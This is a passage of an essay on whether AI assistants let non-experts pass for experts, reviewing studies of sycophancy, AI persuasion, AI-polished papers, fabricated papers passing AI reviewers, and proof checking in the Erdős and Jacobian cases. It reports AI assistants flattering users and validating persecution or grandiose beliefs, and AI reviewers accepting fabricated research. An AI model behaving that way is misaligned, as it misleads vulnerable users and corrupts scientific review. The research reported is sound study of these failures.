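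United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model of this kind of spiral. The user proposes a hunch, the assistant affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the assistant also affirms. Even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable in this model, as in Batista and Griffiths's analysis.

A single case can't show how common such spirals are. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. To protect users' privacy, they used automated tools to rate and group the conversations. One category, "reality distortion potential", covers conversations that could lead the user to false beliefs about the world. They found severe examples in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some of these, Claude had validated elaborate stories of persecution or users'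 claims to a grand spiritual identity, with emphatic replies such as "CONFIRMED".

Praise for a false breakthrough in physics or mathematics would belong in the same category, but the rate covers every kind of distortion, so false scientific theories must be rarer still. Even so, there could be many of them, because ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users when Sharma and colleagues wrote. If each user had one conversation a week, and one conversation in a million produced a theory like Brooks's, there would be 800 new theories a week. The one in a million is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure.

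Sharma and colleagues measured potential effects, and mostly couldn't see what happened after a conversation. They studied each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether a user already held a belief, came to hold it, or dropped it the next day. Some users did seem to have acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be the models or a change in who gave feedback. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits the preference for flattery that Cheng and colleagues found.

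### When assistants correct people

Assistants can also talk people out of false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, about 2,200 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. The researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory, an instruction few believers would give. Instructions also made a large difference in *PseudoBench*, where one agent resisted absurd claims far more often once the instruction to support them was removed from its prompt.

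Newer models may flatter less. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. That August the company reported that its new model, GPT-5, gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time in targeted tests, down from 14.5%. But the ordinary chatbot in the number puzzle ran on GPT-5.1, a later model, and hardly anyone who used it found the rule. Developers can probably test for flattering language more easily than for a one-sided choice of examples, because each example may be accurate.

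An AI system's corrections may not help users who overrate their own ability, because they may ignore them. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports a study in which 249 people solved logic problems with advice from an AI system. Those who overrated their ability tended to rely on the advice too little, rejecting suggestions they should have accepted. An overconfident physicist forecasting an epidemic might likewise accept an assistant's help with the curve but dismiss its warning about testing.

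Using AI may not be enough to teach people how much it helps them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56. People predicted that AI would save them about 56 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. Those who had just used AI for two tasks were more likely to believe it would be faster for the next ones, even though it slowed people down on easy tasks. These were misjudgments about time, not about whether a claim was true.

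Feedback on how people use AI has had mixed results. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave full answers only on request. Some participants also saw messages between exercises about how much help they had asked for and what it meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds that these participants would ask for a full answer, and they did better on a later test without AI. But they predicted their own scores no more accurately than the others. People in this experiment also tended to underrate themselves, so practising with AI does not always make people overconfident.

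Hardly any of these studies tested experts working outside their own field. Researchers recruited most participants from the public online, and the tasks involved logic puzzles, fractions, politics and quarrels. Scientists might do better because they are used to checking results, or worse because they can follow the equations and mistake that for knowing the subject. Fernandes and colleagues found that people who reported more technical knowledge of AI overrated themselves slightly more, but knowing about AI is different from being an expert in another science. A direct test would ask physicists questions about epidemics that epidemiologists can already answer, let half the physicists use an AI assistant, and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy.

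## Do AI-assisted claims look more expert than they are?

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the modern version the novice/expert problem. Two apparent experts disagree, and a novice has to decide which to believe without being able to judge the question itself.

Specialists can judge a colleague's claims more easily because they can compare them with what they already know about the subject. A scientist who reads a paper from another field usually can't do this, so she is a novice too.

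Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that novices can use to judge experts: how well each expert argues and answers objections, how many other experts agree, what people qualified to judge experts think of them (including the degrees they hold), what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before. An AI assistant helps most with the arguing, because it can draft the retired shopkeeper a fluent answer to any objection an epidemiologist raises. It can't give him a degree or a history of correct forecasts.

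Neil Levy accepts that people use this kind of evidence, but he argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that it is little help to someone who doesn't know whom to trust. A smooth rebuttal shows that a speaker knows the debate and argues well, which is also true of a well-prepared industry spokesman. Agreement among experts means less if they merely copied one another, but it takes a specialist to judge how much scientists in a field should rely on each other. Track records can be hard to interpret too. A driver whose new brake pads work can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

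A novice who researches enough to settle such points is judging questions in someone else's field, which Levy considers the novice's version of trespassing. He thinks people mostly extend the trust they already have, as when someone who trusts a university also trusts its professors. Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, points out that even novices who have correctly identified an expert may not notice when the expert moves to a subject he doesn't know, as Pauling did.

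Most readers therefore depend on signs of expertise that they can see without being experts themselves.

### Polish as a costly signal

Before AI, people usually had to read a lot of epidemiology to write like epidemiologists. As they learned the vocabulary, the usual order of sections and how to word a cautious conclusion, they also gained some knowledge of the subject. A reader in a hurry could therefore treat fluent prose in the field's expected form as rough evidence of competence.

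The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why such signals can work. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies his idea to job applications. Every applicant could improve their chances by putting more effort into an application, but only the more able applicants find it worthwhile, because the work is easier for them.

The same reasoning applies to papers. Suppose that being taken for an expert is worth 100 hours of work to an author. An epidemiologist needs 40 hours to write a polished paper, while an outsider needs 300 because they must first learn the field's conventions. Only the epidemiologist will write one. If an assistant halves both figures, the outsider still needs 150 hours and still won't write one. But if it cuts both to 5 hours, the outsider will write one too, and readers can't tell the two apart by their prose.

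A second illustration, also with invented numbers, shows how much a reader could lose. Imagine 1,000 papers, of which 30% are sound. Before AI, 90% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones are polished. By Bayes's rule, the chance that a polished paper is sound is

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66%

If AI raises the two shares of polished papers to 95% and 90%, the chance falls to 31%.

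| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Polished papers that are sound | 270 | 285 |
| Polished papers that are unsound | 140 | 630 |
| Chance that a polished paper is sound | 66% | 31% |
| Unpolished papers | 590 | 85 |
| Chance that an unpolished paper is sound | 5% | 18% |

With AI, a polished paper is only slightly more likely to be sound than papers in general, 30% of which are sound. An editor who rejected every unpolished paper would once have turned away 590 papers, only 30 of them sound. With AI, the same rule rejects 85 papers, 15 of them sound. The other 15 sound papers now pass, which helps their writers, who may have good results but write in a second language.

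The result depends on how much more likely sound papers are to be polished than unsound ones. In this example, sound papers were 4.5 times as likely to be polished before AI and 1.06 times as likely with it. If people writing unsound papers relied on AI much more than others did, the ratio could fall below one, and polish would then be evidence that a paper is unsound.

### Complex prose in preprints

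Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found something like this in 2.1 million preprints posted on three large servers between January 2018 and June 2024. They identified AI-assisted papers by comparing the wording of their abstracts with older abstracts and with GPT-3.5's rewrites of those older abstracts. They measured the prose's complexity with a standard readability formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. They counted a preprint as good if a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024.

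More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The researchers found the same reversal for promotional language and in the scores that reviewers gave 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated prose often disguises weak science. But reviewers gave those papers lower scores, so if the science was weak, the prose often failed to hide it. The reviewers may have noticed the weakness, or they may have recognised an AI model's style and marked it down, which would produce the same pattern even if the science was just as good.

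The method also probably misses authors who heavily edit what an assistant writes. The papers it identified may therefore come disproportionately from careless authors, which would make AI assistance look worse than it is.

The reversal may not last. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that, up to September 2024, AI had modified at most 22% of the content of computer science papers and 9% in mathematics. By the end of 2025, most biomedical papers showed signs of AI. Once nearly everyone uses AI, complex prose will probably be uninformative rather than a bad sign.

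Reference lists may also be becoming less useful for judging expertise. Citing only a field's most famous papers can reveal that a writer is an outsider. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI began to cite slightly newer work and, on two of the three servers, more books, with no shift towards highly cited papers. This may be good for scholarship, but it makes outsiders harder to spot.

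### What employers did

Job applications resemble unsolicited papers in some ways, since strangers submit short texts and a busy reader chooses among them quickly. Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and mid-2024. Each applicant named a price and wrote a short proposal, and the researchers used a language model to grade how well each proposal was tailored to the job.

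Before ChatGPT, employers valued a one-standard-deviation improvement in a proposal as much as a $25.67 price cut, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. They had good reason to, because applicants who spent longer on a proposal tended to write a better one and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average applicant spent only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal, but even a small effort can make a signal informative if careless applicants won't make it.

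By 2024 the value of a better proposal had fallen to $14.85, and better proposals no longer predicted good work. Employers relied more on applicants' reputations on the site, and the value of a reputation score one standard deviation higher rose from $27.96 to $46.24.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which applicants can't signal their ability through written proposals at all. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation is an extreme case, since employers on the real site could still learn a little from proposals.

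*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site after it introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer contacted its writer fell by 52%. The drop began within a month and was larger among experienced employers. It also affected people who wrote their letters without the tool, since employers couldn't tell who had used it. The correlation between reputation and being contacted rose by 22%, which may favour established workers over newcomers. The researchers found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages.

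AI-written letters evidently didn't fool these employers for long. But employers soon find out whether a website works, while someone who reads a paper on vitamin D may never learn whether it was right, so scientific readers will probably take longer to adjust. If they do, a newcomer who has learned a field will no longer be able to show it by writing well.

### Unsound papers and AI reviewers

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept convincing papers with no research behind them. An AI agent running on GPT-5 wrote papers about AI research and made up the results. Three other OpenAI models reviewed them. To set realistic standards for acceptance, the researchers first had these models score 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions with known human decisions.

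The AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of the fabricated papers, depending on the set-up. They often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. When the researchers tried to improve detection of fabrication, the AI reviewers did barely better than chance.

This is a good reason not to leave acceptance decisions to reviewers like these. It is weaker evidence about people who make claims outside their expertise, because they don't usually invent their data. A careful fabricator can make a whole paper consistent, while an honest but mistaken paper often contains an error that a reader with the right knowledge could find. Jiang and colleagues also tested no human reviewers, and the persuasiveness scores in *PseudoBench* came mostly from a model.

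The evidence about people is less direct, and it is mixed. The ICLR reviewers gave low scores to wordy AI-assisted papers, but the editor quoted in *Generative AI in Publishing* found that better presentation made papers harder to reject at first screening. Both could be right, because a reviewer spends much longer on a paper than an editor who is deciding whether to send it for review.

### Persuasion in conversation

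*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 online conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI system or a person.

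Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

The AI systems seem to have won by producing more claims. They answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

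Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Levy would probably expect this, since he thinks novices who judge experts by their arguments are mostly judging their rhetoric.

These results may not apply well to scientific readers. A paper's author has months to collect claims, so typing speed hardly matters, and readers can stop to look things up. The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy, where people's values matter as well as the evidence. The AI systems' advantage was smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0). But someone who knows more than most people about a policy is not a specialist, so this is weak evidence of how a referee would respond.

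The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This is somewhat reassuring about public opinion, but a referee usually makes a recommendation long before then.

The findings probably apply best to online arguments. With an assistant, someone defending a new theory of dark matter can answer each objection at length within seconds, in front of people who can't tell which claims are false. A physicist who stops to check the claims will fall behind. Something similar could happen in peer review if an author answers a one-page report with a ten-page reply, although a reviewer can take a week to check it.

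### Discounting AI text and finding other signs

Readers could protect themselves by trusting AI-written text less, as the employers did with tailored proposals. Labels may not be enough to make them do so, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Distrusting every paper with signs of AI would also rule out most papers.

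Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors and reviewers to rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, as employers did. Relying on reputation would protect readers from the shopkeeper's forecast but not from Pauling or Seitz, whose reputations were part of the problem. It would also count against an unknown outsider who is right.

Other signs reveal more about the work itself, but most have limits. Public data reassure readers that an author didn't invent the numbers, but the formulaic NHANES papers used public data and many of their results were still unreliable. Shared code lets readers repeat an analysis, but they will also repeat any mistake in its design, and an assistant can write the code. A record of correct predictions is harder to fake, but it takes years to build, so newcomers don't have one.

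In mathematics, authors can write a proof in a formal language and run it through a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step. If the software accepts the proof, readers don't have to trust the author or judge the proof by how well the paper is written. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper.

### Three readers of one paper

The retired accountant's paper on vitamin D and depression uses real survey data and a standard regression, and her assistant has written it in the style of an epidemiology journal. But the regression doesn't adjust for diet or food security.

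A reader with no scientific training may see only the abstract, or a post that quotes it. That reader couldn't have judged the paper before AI either, and might have believed a clumsier version. Levy notes that television viewers respond to cues as slight as a caption naming a speaker's institution. The petition that Seitz backed used a similar cue, since it was sent out with a paper made to look like an Academy publication. With AI, the accountant can make a paper look expert without meaning to deceive anyone.

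A physicist may lose more than a lay reader, because polish used to be more informative to her. She has read enough papers to know that competent authors report confidence intervals, discuss limitations and word their conclusions carefully. She can also confirm that the accountant ran the regression correctly, which may make her more confident, but she has no particular reason to ask about food security. This is only a guess based on how polish signals expertise, since these studies didn't test scientists reading outside their own fields. It matters because editors of broad journals and moderators of preprint servers often have to read papers outside theirs.

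A nutritional epidemiologist would probably see within minutes what is missing from the list of adjustments, however good the prose is. Similar papers have been published, so specialists don't always catch such omissions. Even when they do, AI has given them more to read. The epidemiologist might once have stopped at an abstract that misused the field's terms, but now she has to read as far as the methods.

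## Can an AI assistant stand in for the expert colleague?

The retired accountant could have asked a nutritional epidemiologist to read her paper before she sent it anywhere. She probably doesn't know one, but she has an AI assistant. If she asked it to criticise her regression, it might well ask whether her depressed subjects had enough to eat.

Perhaps people who use an assistant like this are not trespassing at all. A trespasser lacks a field's evidence, its skills, or both, and can gain an easement by having an expert in that field test the answer. Someone defending AI-assisted outsiders could argue as follows:

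1. The assistant supplies the field's evidence, because its training covers more of the literature than any colleague has read and it can search for the rest.
2. It applies the field's skills, such as choosing a statistical model or constructing a proof.
3. It criticises the user's answer when asked.
4. An easement requires nothing more, so the user is not trespassing.

The assistant will also discuss a stranger's theory at length, which few experts will do. The argument doesn't require the user to become an expert. Ballantyne accepts that novices can sometimes answer a field's questions responsibly by trusting experts' testimony, so the assistant only has to be as trustworthy as the expert it replaces.

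Some researchers think an AI assistant can't stand in for an expert colleague because of how it works. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models continue patterns in text without forming beliefs or evaluating evidence. A search engine leaves its user to compare documents, while a chatbot gives a single fluent answer, which they think gives users "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". That may describe many users well, but it doesn't show that an assistant can't fill the role. A pregnancy test has no beliefs either, and people reasonably rely on it because they know how often it is right. Whether an assistant can stand in for the colleague therefore depends on how good its evidence, skills and criticism are for the question at hand.

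### An amateur's prompt

The best evidence for the argument comes from mathematics. A website collects more than 1,000 problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old from southwest England, gave number 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt and got back a proof. He had no advanced training in mathematics and had not attended university. He said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that he hadn't known what the problem was.

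The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no number divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Each number *a* in the set has a score of 1/(*a* log *a*), and the set's total is the sum of these scores. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in 1966 that if all the numbers are large, the total can be at most slightly above 1. The best earlier result, by the Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman, put the limit at about 1.399.

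In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) explain the method that GPT-5.4 Pro's output suggested. The method starts at a number and repeatedly divides it by a randomly chosen prime or prime power that divides it, with probabilities from a standard formula in number theory. From 12, for example, the next number is 6 or 3, with a 28% chance each, or 4, with a 44% chance. Each number in the chain divides all the earlier ones, so a chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of reaching each member therefore add up to no more than 1. With suitable starting points, the chance of reaching a large number *a* is very close to its score, so the scores can't add up to much more than 1 either.

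Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one of the paper's authors, told the magazine that everyone who had worked on the problem had started with the same standard moves and gone slightly wrong at the first one. The model used a formula well known in related areas that nobody had thought to apply to this problem. In this case the assistant had the evidence and skills the problem needed, and it avoided a habit that had misled the specialists.

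People did most of the testing, though. Price sent the output to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it was unusual and alerted experts. Lichtman said that the raw proof was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened it. The final paper has eight authors, including Price. According to its disclosure, people wrote and reviewed the final proofs, using the AI-generated ones as starting points where appropriate.

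Price posted the output as a "supposed" solution on a website where specialists would see it, so he had hardly passed judgment on the problem. The retired engineer might similarly ask physicists to find the mistake in his reasoning about dark matter. If Price had an easement, it came from Barreto, Lichtman and the other people who read the proof.

Price and Barreto also ask ChatGPT for criticism. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that they routinely give it its own proofs, have it find the errors, and make it try again until it responds that the proof looks correct. Many mathematicians now check their own text in a similar way. But language models miss many errors and report others that don't exist, and stopping at the first approval makes the missed errors more likely to get through. Suppose a proof has a flaw that no revision will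 fix, and each check independently has an 80% chance of catching it. The proof has a 20% chance of passing a single check, but the chance that it passes at least one of ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Revisions do repair many errors in practice, so the routine is still useful, but the final approval is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

### How often it works

We hear much more about Price's success than about the people who tried the same thing and failed. Tao calls this one of the biggest biases in judging how often AI tools succeed, because people have little reason to report a failed attempt and few others would share the report.

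Many of the successes are also smaller than they sound. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly by finding solutions already published. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* explains that the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. Hardly anyone had seriously tried many of the easier ones, so an amateur who solves one of these has done something useful but has not outdone generations of experts.

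OpenAI's release of October 2026 gives a better idea of the success rate. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) says that the manuscripts reported progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model made progress on about 9% of them, which is extraordinary for open problems. An outsider with a model this good could produce a lot of real mathematics, but would need some way to distinguish it from the model's output on the other 91%.

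### A counterexample anyone can check

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If a quantity called the map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never folds or crushes the space around a point. The conjecture said that another polynomial map could then always reverse it.

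Alpöge found this map with the AI model Claude Fable 5:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. Anyone who can multiply fractions can check the three points. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Computer algebra software can calculate the determinant.

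In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao contrasts this quick check with the difficulty of finding the map. For the determinant to be constant, 1,299 coefficients must be zero, but a typical polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to succeed.

Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes Alpöge as a mathematician working at Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that his announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The case therefore doesn't show that amateurs can make such discoveries. But the map would have been equally correct if someone without his training had posted it.

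Claims that are harder to check have fared differently. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, two famous twentieth-century mathematicians, were among those who claimed to have proved the conjecture. Their reputations did not make their arguments easier to follow, and other people later found subtle errors in them.

Ballantyne notes in a footnote that Socrates, who questioned politicians and poets about their supposed wisdom, didn't need their expertise to show that they had contradicted themselves. Similarly, checking that the map sends three points to the same place takes very little algebraic geometry, though explaining why the map exists takes much more. Tao wrote his post partly to explain it to himself.

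An assistant can also miss recent results, because its knowledge can stop at the end of its training unless it searches for something newer. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the counterexample's discovery, whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that no one had found a counterexample. An algebraic geometer would probably have heard about it by then.

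### Knowing what not to read

Harry Collins, the sociologist who co-wrote *Dr. Golem*, thinks assistants lack an ability more important than access to recent news, which is knowing what not to read. *Large language models eroding science understanding*, which he wrote with colleagues, argues that scientists need this ability. Physicists learn it by spending years among other physicists, and can then dismiss most fringe papers without much thought. A language model has not learned from scientists in this way. Collins and his colleagues expect it to give mainstream answers most of the time only because mainstream science dominates online writing about technical subjects.

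To show how easily someone could change this, they made two customised versions of ChatGPT running on GPT-5.1, one for questions about the fine-structure constant, a number important in atomic physics, and one for questions about gravitational waves. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an archive of alternative theories, most of them by qualified scientists who can write in the usual style. They told the chatbots to treat these papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and the team didn't retrain the model.

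Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. The standard version of GPT-5.1 mostly scored between 6 and 10, and the customised versions between 0 and 2. Asked whether a formula could express the fine-structure constant, the standard version answered that no valid formula exists, while the customised version offered several. Both physicists gave the customised answer zero. Collins and colleagues saw no reason why non-specialists would find such answers unconvincing, though they didn't test this.

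The low scores are to be expected, since the chatbots were following instructions. The standard model's scores even support using the assistant as a colleague, because they suggest that on well-known questions it has picked up much of the field's judgment about what to ignore. But a user can accidentally recreate Collins and colleagues' setup. Someone with a theory about the fine-structure constant has probably collected papers that support it, and may upload ten of them and ask the assistant to build on them. The assistant's evidence is then whatever the user selected, which undermines the first premise.

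A less formal test comes closer to what a colleague does. The researchers asked several language models to write a physics journal paper reporting the detection of a 1,000-solar-mass black hole merging with a 10-solar-mass neutron star. Neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models noticed the problem. None noticed that the signal's frequency would also be too low for LIGO, the detector in the story, to identify the black hole. A physicist in the field would have objected before writing the paper. However, the prompt asked for a paper rather than criticism, which also made agents more compliant in *PseudoBench*. More recent models may do better.

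Collins wrote that prompt, although he isn't a physicist. He has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers and has twice passed for one in tests where he and a real physicist answered the same questions. Levy and Varley would probably say he had learned where the guardrails are. An outsider can evidently acquire much of a field's judgment, but Collins did it by talking to its members for decades.

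### Novices in a laboratory

An assistant's skills also have to be usable by someone who lacks them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on a series of biology tasks, with objectives but no protocols. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best language models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

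Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. So few succeeded that AI could still have helped or hurt by a fairly large amount. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), though this difference could have been due to chance. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

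Some of the difficulty was physical, since people don't learn to handle a pipette from text alone, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. But the AI group also struggled to design a piece of DNA, which is mostly desk work. The models often gave them wrong sequences and wrong reagents. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the other group, but was about equally likely to request the right ones. A molecular biologist might have noticed the mistakes, but these participants had no way to judge the models' answers.

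Over the course of the trial, participants who had AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Weeks of failed experiments seem to have corrected the first group's expectations. Someone who writes a theory of dark matter gets no such correction, because mistakes in a document don't cause a visible failure.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence of what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do for the same people. It is better evidence of a problem that could persist, which is that when users can't recognise an assistant's mistakes, its error rate limits the skill they gain.

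### Judging research proposals

A good colleague also tells an outsider when an idea isn't worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models make such judgments about AI safety research. An AI model wrote 135 research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident that one was clearly better.

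The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error was about ten percentage points. Most of the other models did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that other human researchers would agree with the researcher's choices 77% of the time. Some models changed their preference by up to 25 percentage points when they saw the two proposals in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. An outsider would find that bias hard to notice, because a colleague who engages closely with a question seems like a good one.

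Before discussion, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons between proposals that answered the same question, about what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments in which researchers were strongly confident. If experts disagree this much, one expert's approval of a research idea is also weak grounds for confidence. The labels also record researchers' preferences, and nobody knows which projects would have succeeded. A reader of the paper on the forum LessWrong estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

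AI safety is a young field whose questions are often hard to settle. The same kind of model that helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture was barely better than chance at predicting which proposals its researchers would like. Part of the reason must be that a counterexample is either right or wrong, and developers can train and test models on problems with definite answers. So an outsider's success with an assistant in mathematics is a poor guide to how well it will do on a question of judgment.

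### What a proof checker certifies

Most proofs are much longer than Alpöge's formula. Castelvecchi quotes the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams as saying that AI can write convincing proofs with mistakes that take a long time to find. A proof checker can find such mistakes if someone writes the proof as code.

Lean checks proofs with a small central program called the kernel. Other people can export the proof and check it with separate software. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, says that without the verifier, "an AI said so" is not mathematics. Barreto used software from the company Math Inc. to put the proof of problem 1196 into Lean, so nobody has to take his word or Price's that the argument works.

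Lean can help eminent mathematicians too. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist, had some doubts about one of his own proofs. According to slides from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections, and simplified it, without fully understanding it. This is the clearest case of software replacing a credential, because if professionals can certify an argument they don't fully understand, an amateur probably could too.

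But the checker certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant. Problem 1196 shows how easily this could happen. The theorem is that there is a constant *C* such that, for every primitive set whose numbers are all at least *x*, the scores add up to at most 1 + *C*/log *x*. Suppose an assistant instead wrote that for every such set there is a constant *C* for which this holds. This version sounds almost the same, but it follows at once from a result Erdős proved in 1935, because one could choose a large enough *C* after seeing the total. Lean would accept a correct proof of either version. An amateur might miss the difference, which a number theorist would see immediately, and announce that he had solved the problem.

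A checker also can't determine whether a result is new. Several times, people have announced that an AI had solved an open problem, then learned that a solution had already been published. A checker can't provide understanding either. Physics World describes an argument by the mathematician David Bessis that people can't always follow proofs written for Lean, so mathematicians may learn that a theorem is true without learning why.

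OpenAI's 722 manuscripts raised several of these problems at once. According to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which promotes Lean, about 45% of them came with code that a computer could check, leaving roughly 400 that somebody has to read. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but a day is a short time to look for mistakes.

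The same month, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, but *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) records their complaint that the proof had not properly credited the earlier human work it relied on. If a leading AI company can get this wrong, an amateur who has never read the earlier work will find it even harder to get right. Alexeev and colleagues gave credit more carefully. They listed what GPT-5.4 Pro had contributed to each theorem, named the people who had independently found a key formula, and thanked the website where many of the ideas first appeared.

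Proof checkers also don't yet cover all of mathematics. Castelvecchi reported in May 2026 that most current research was still hard to express in Lean, though AI has since greatly sped up that work. Outside mathematics, there is usually no formal statement to check. No software can certify that a study of vitamin D and depression adjusted for the right factors, because that depends on what causes depression.

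### When an assistant's approval is enough

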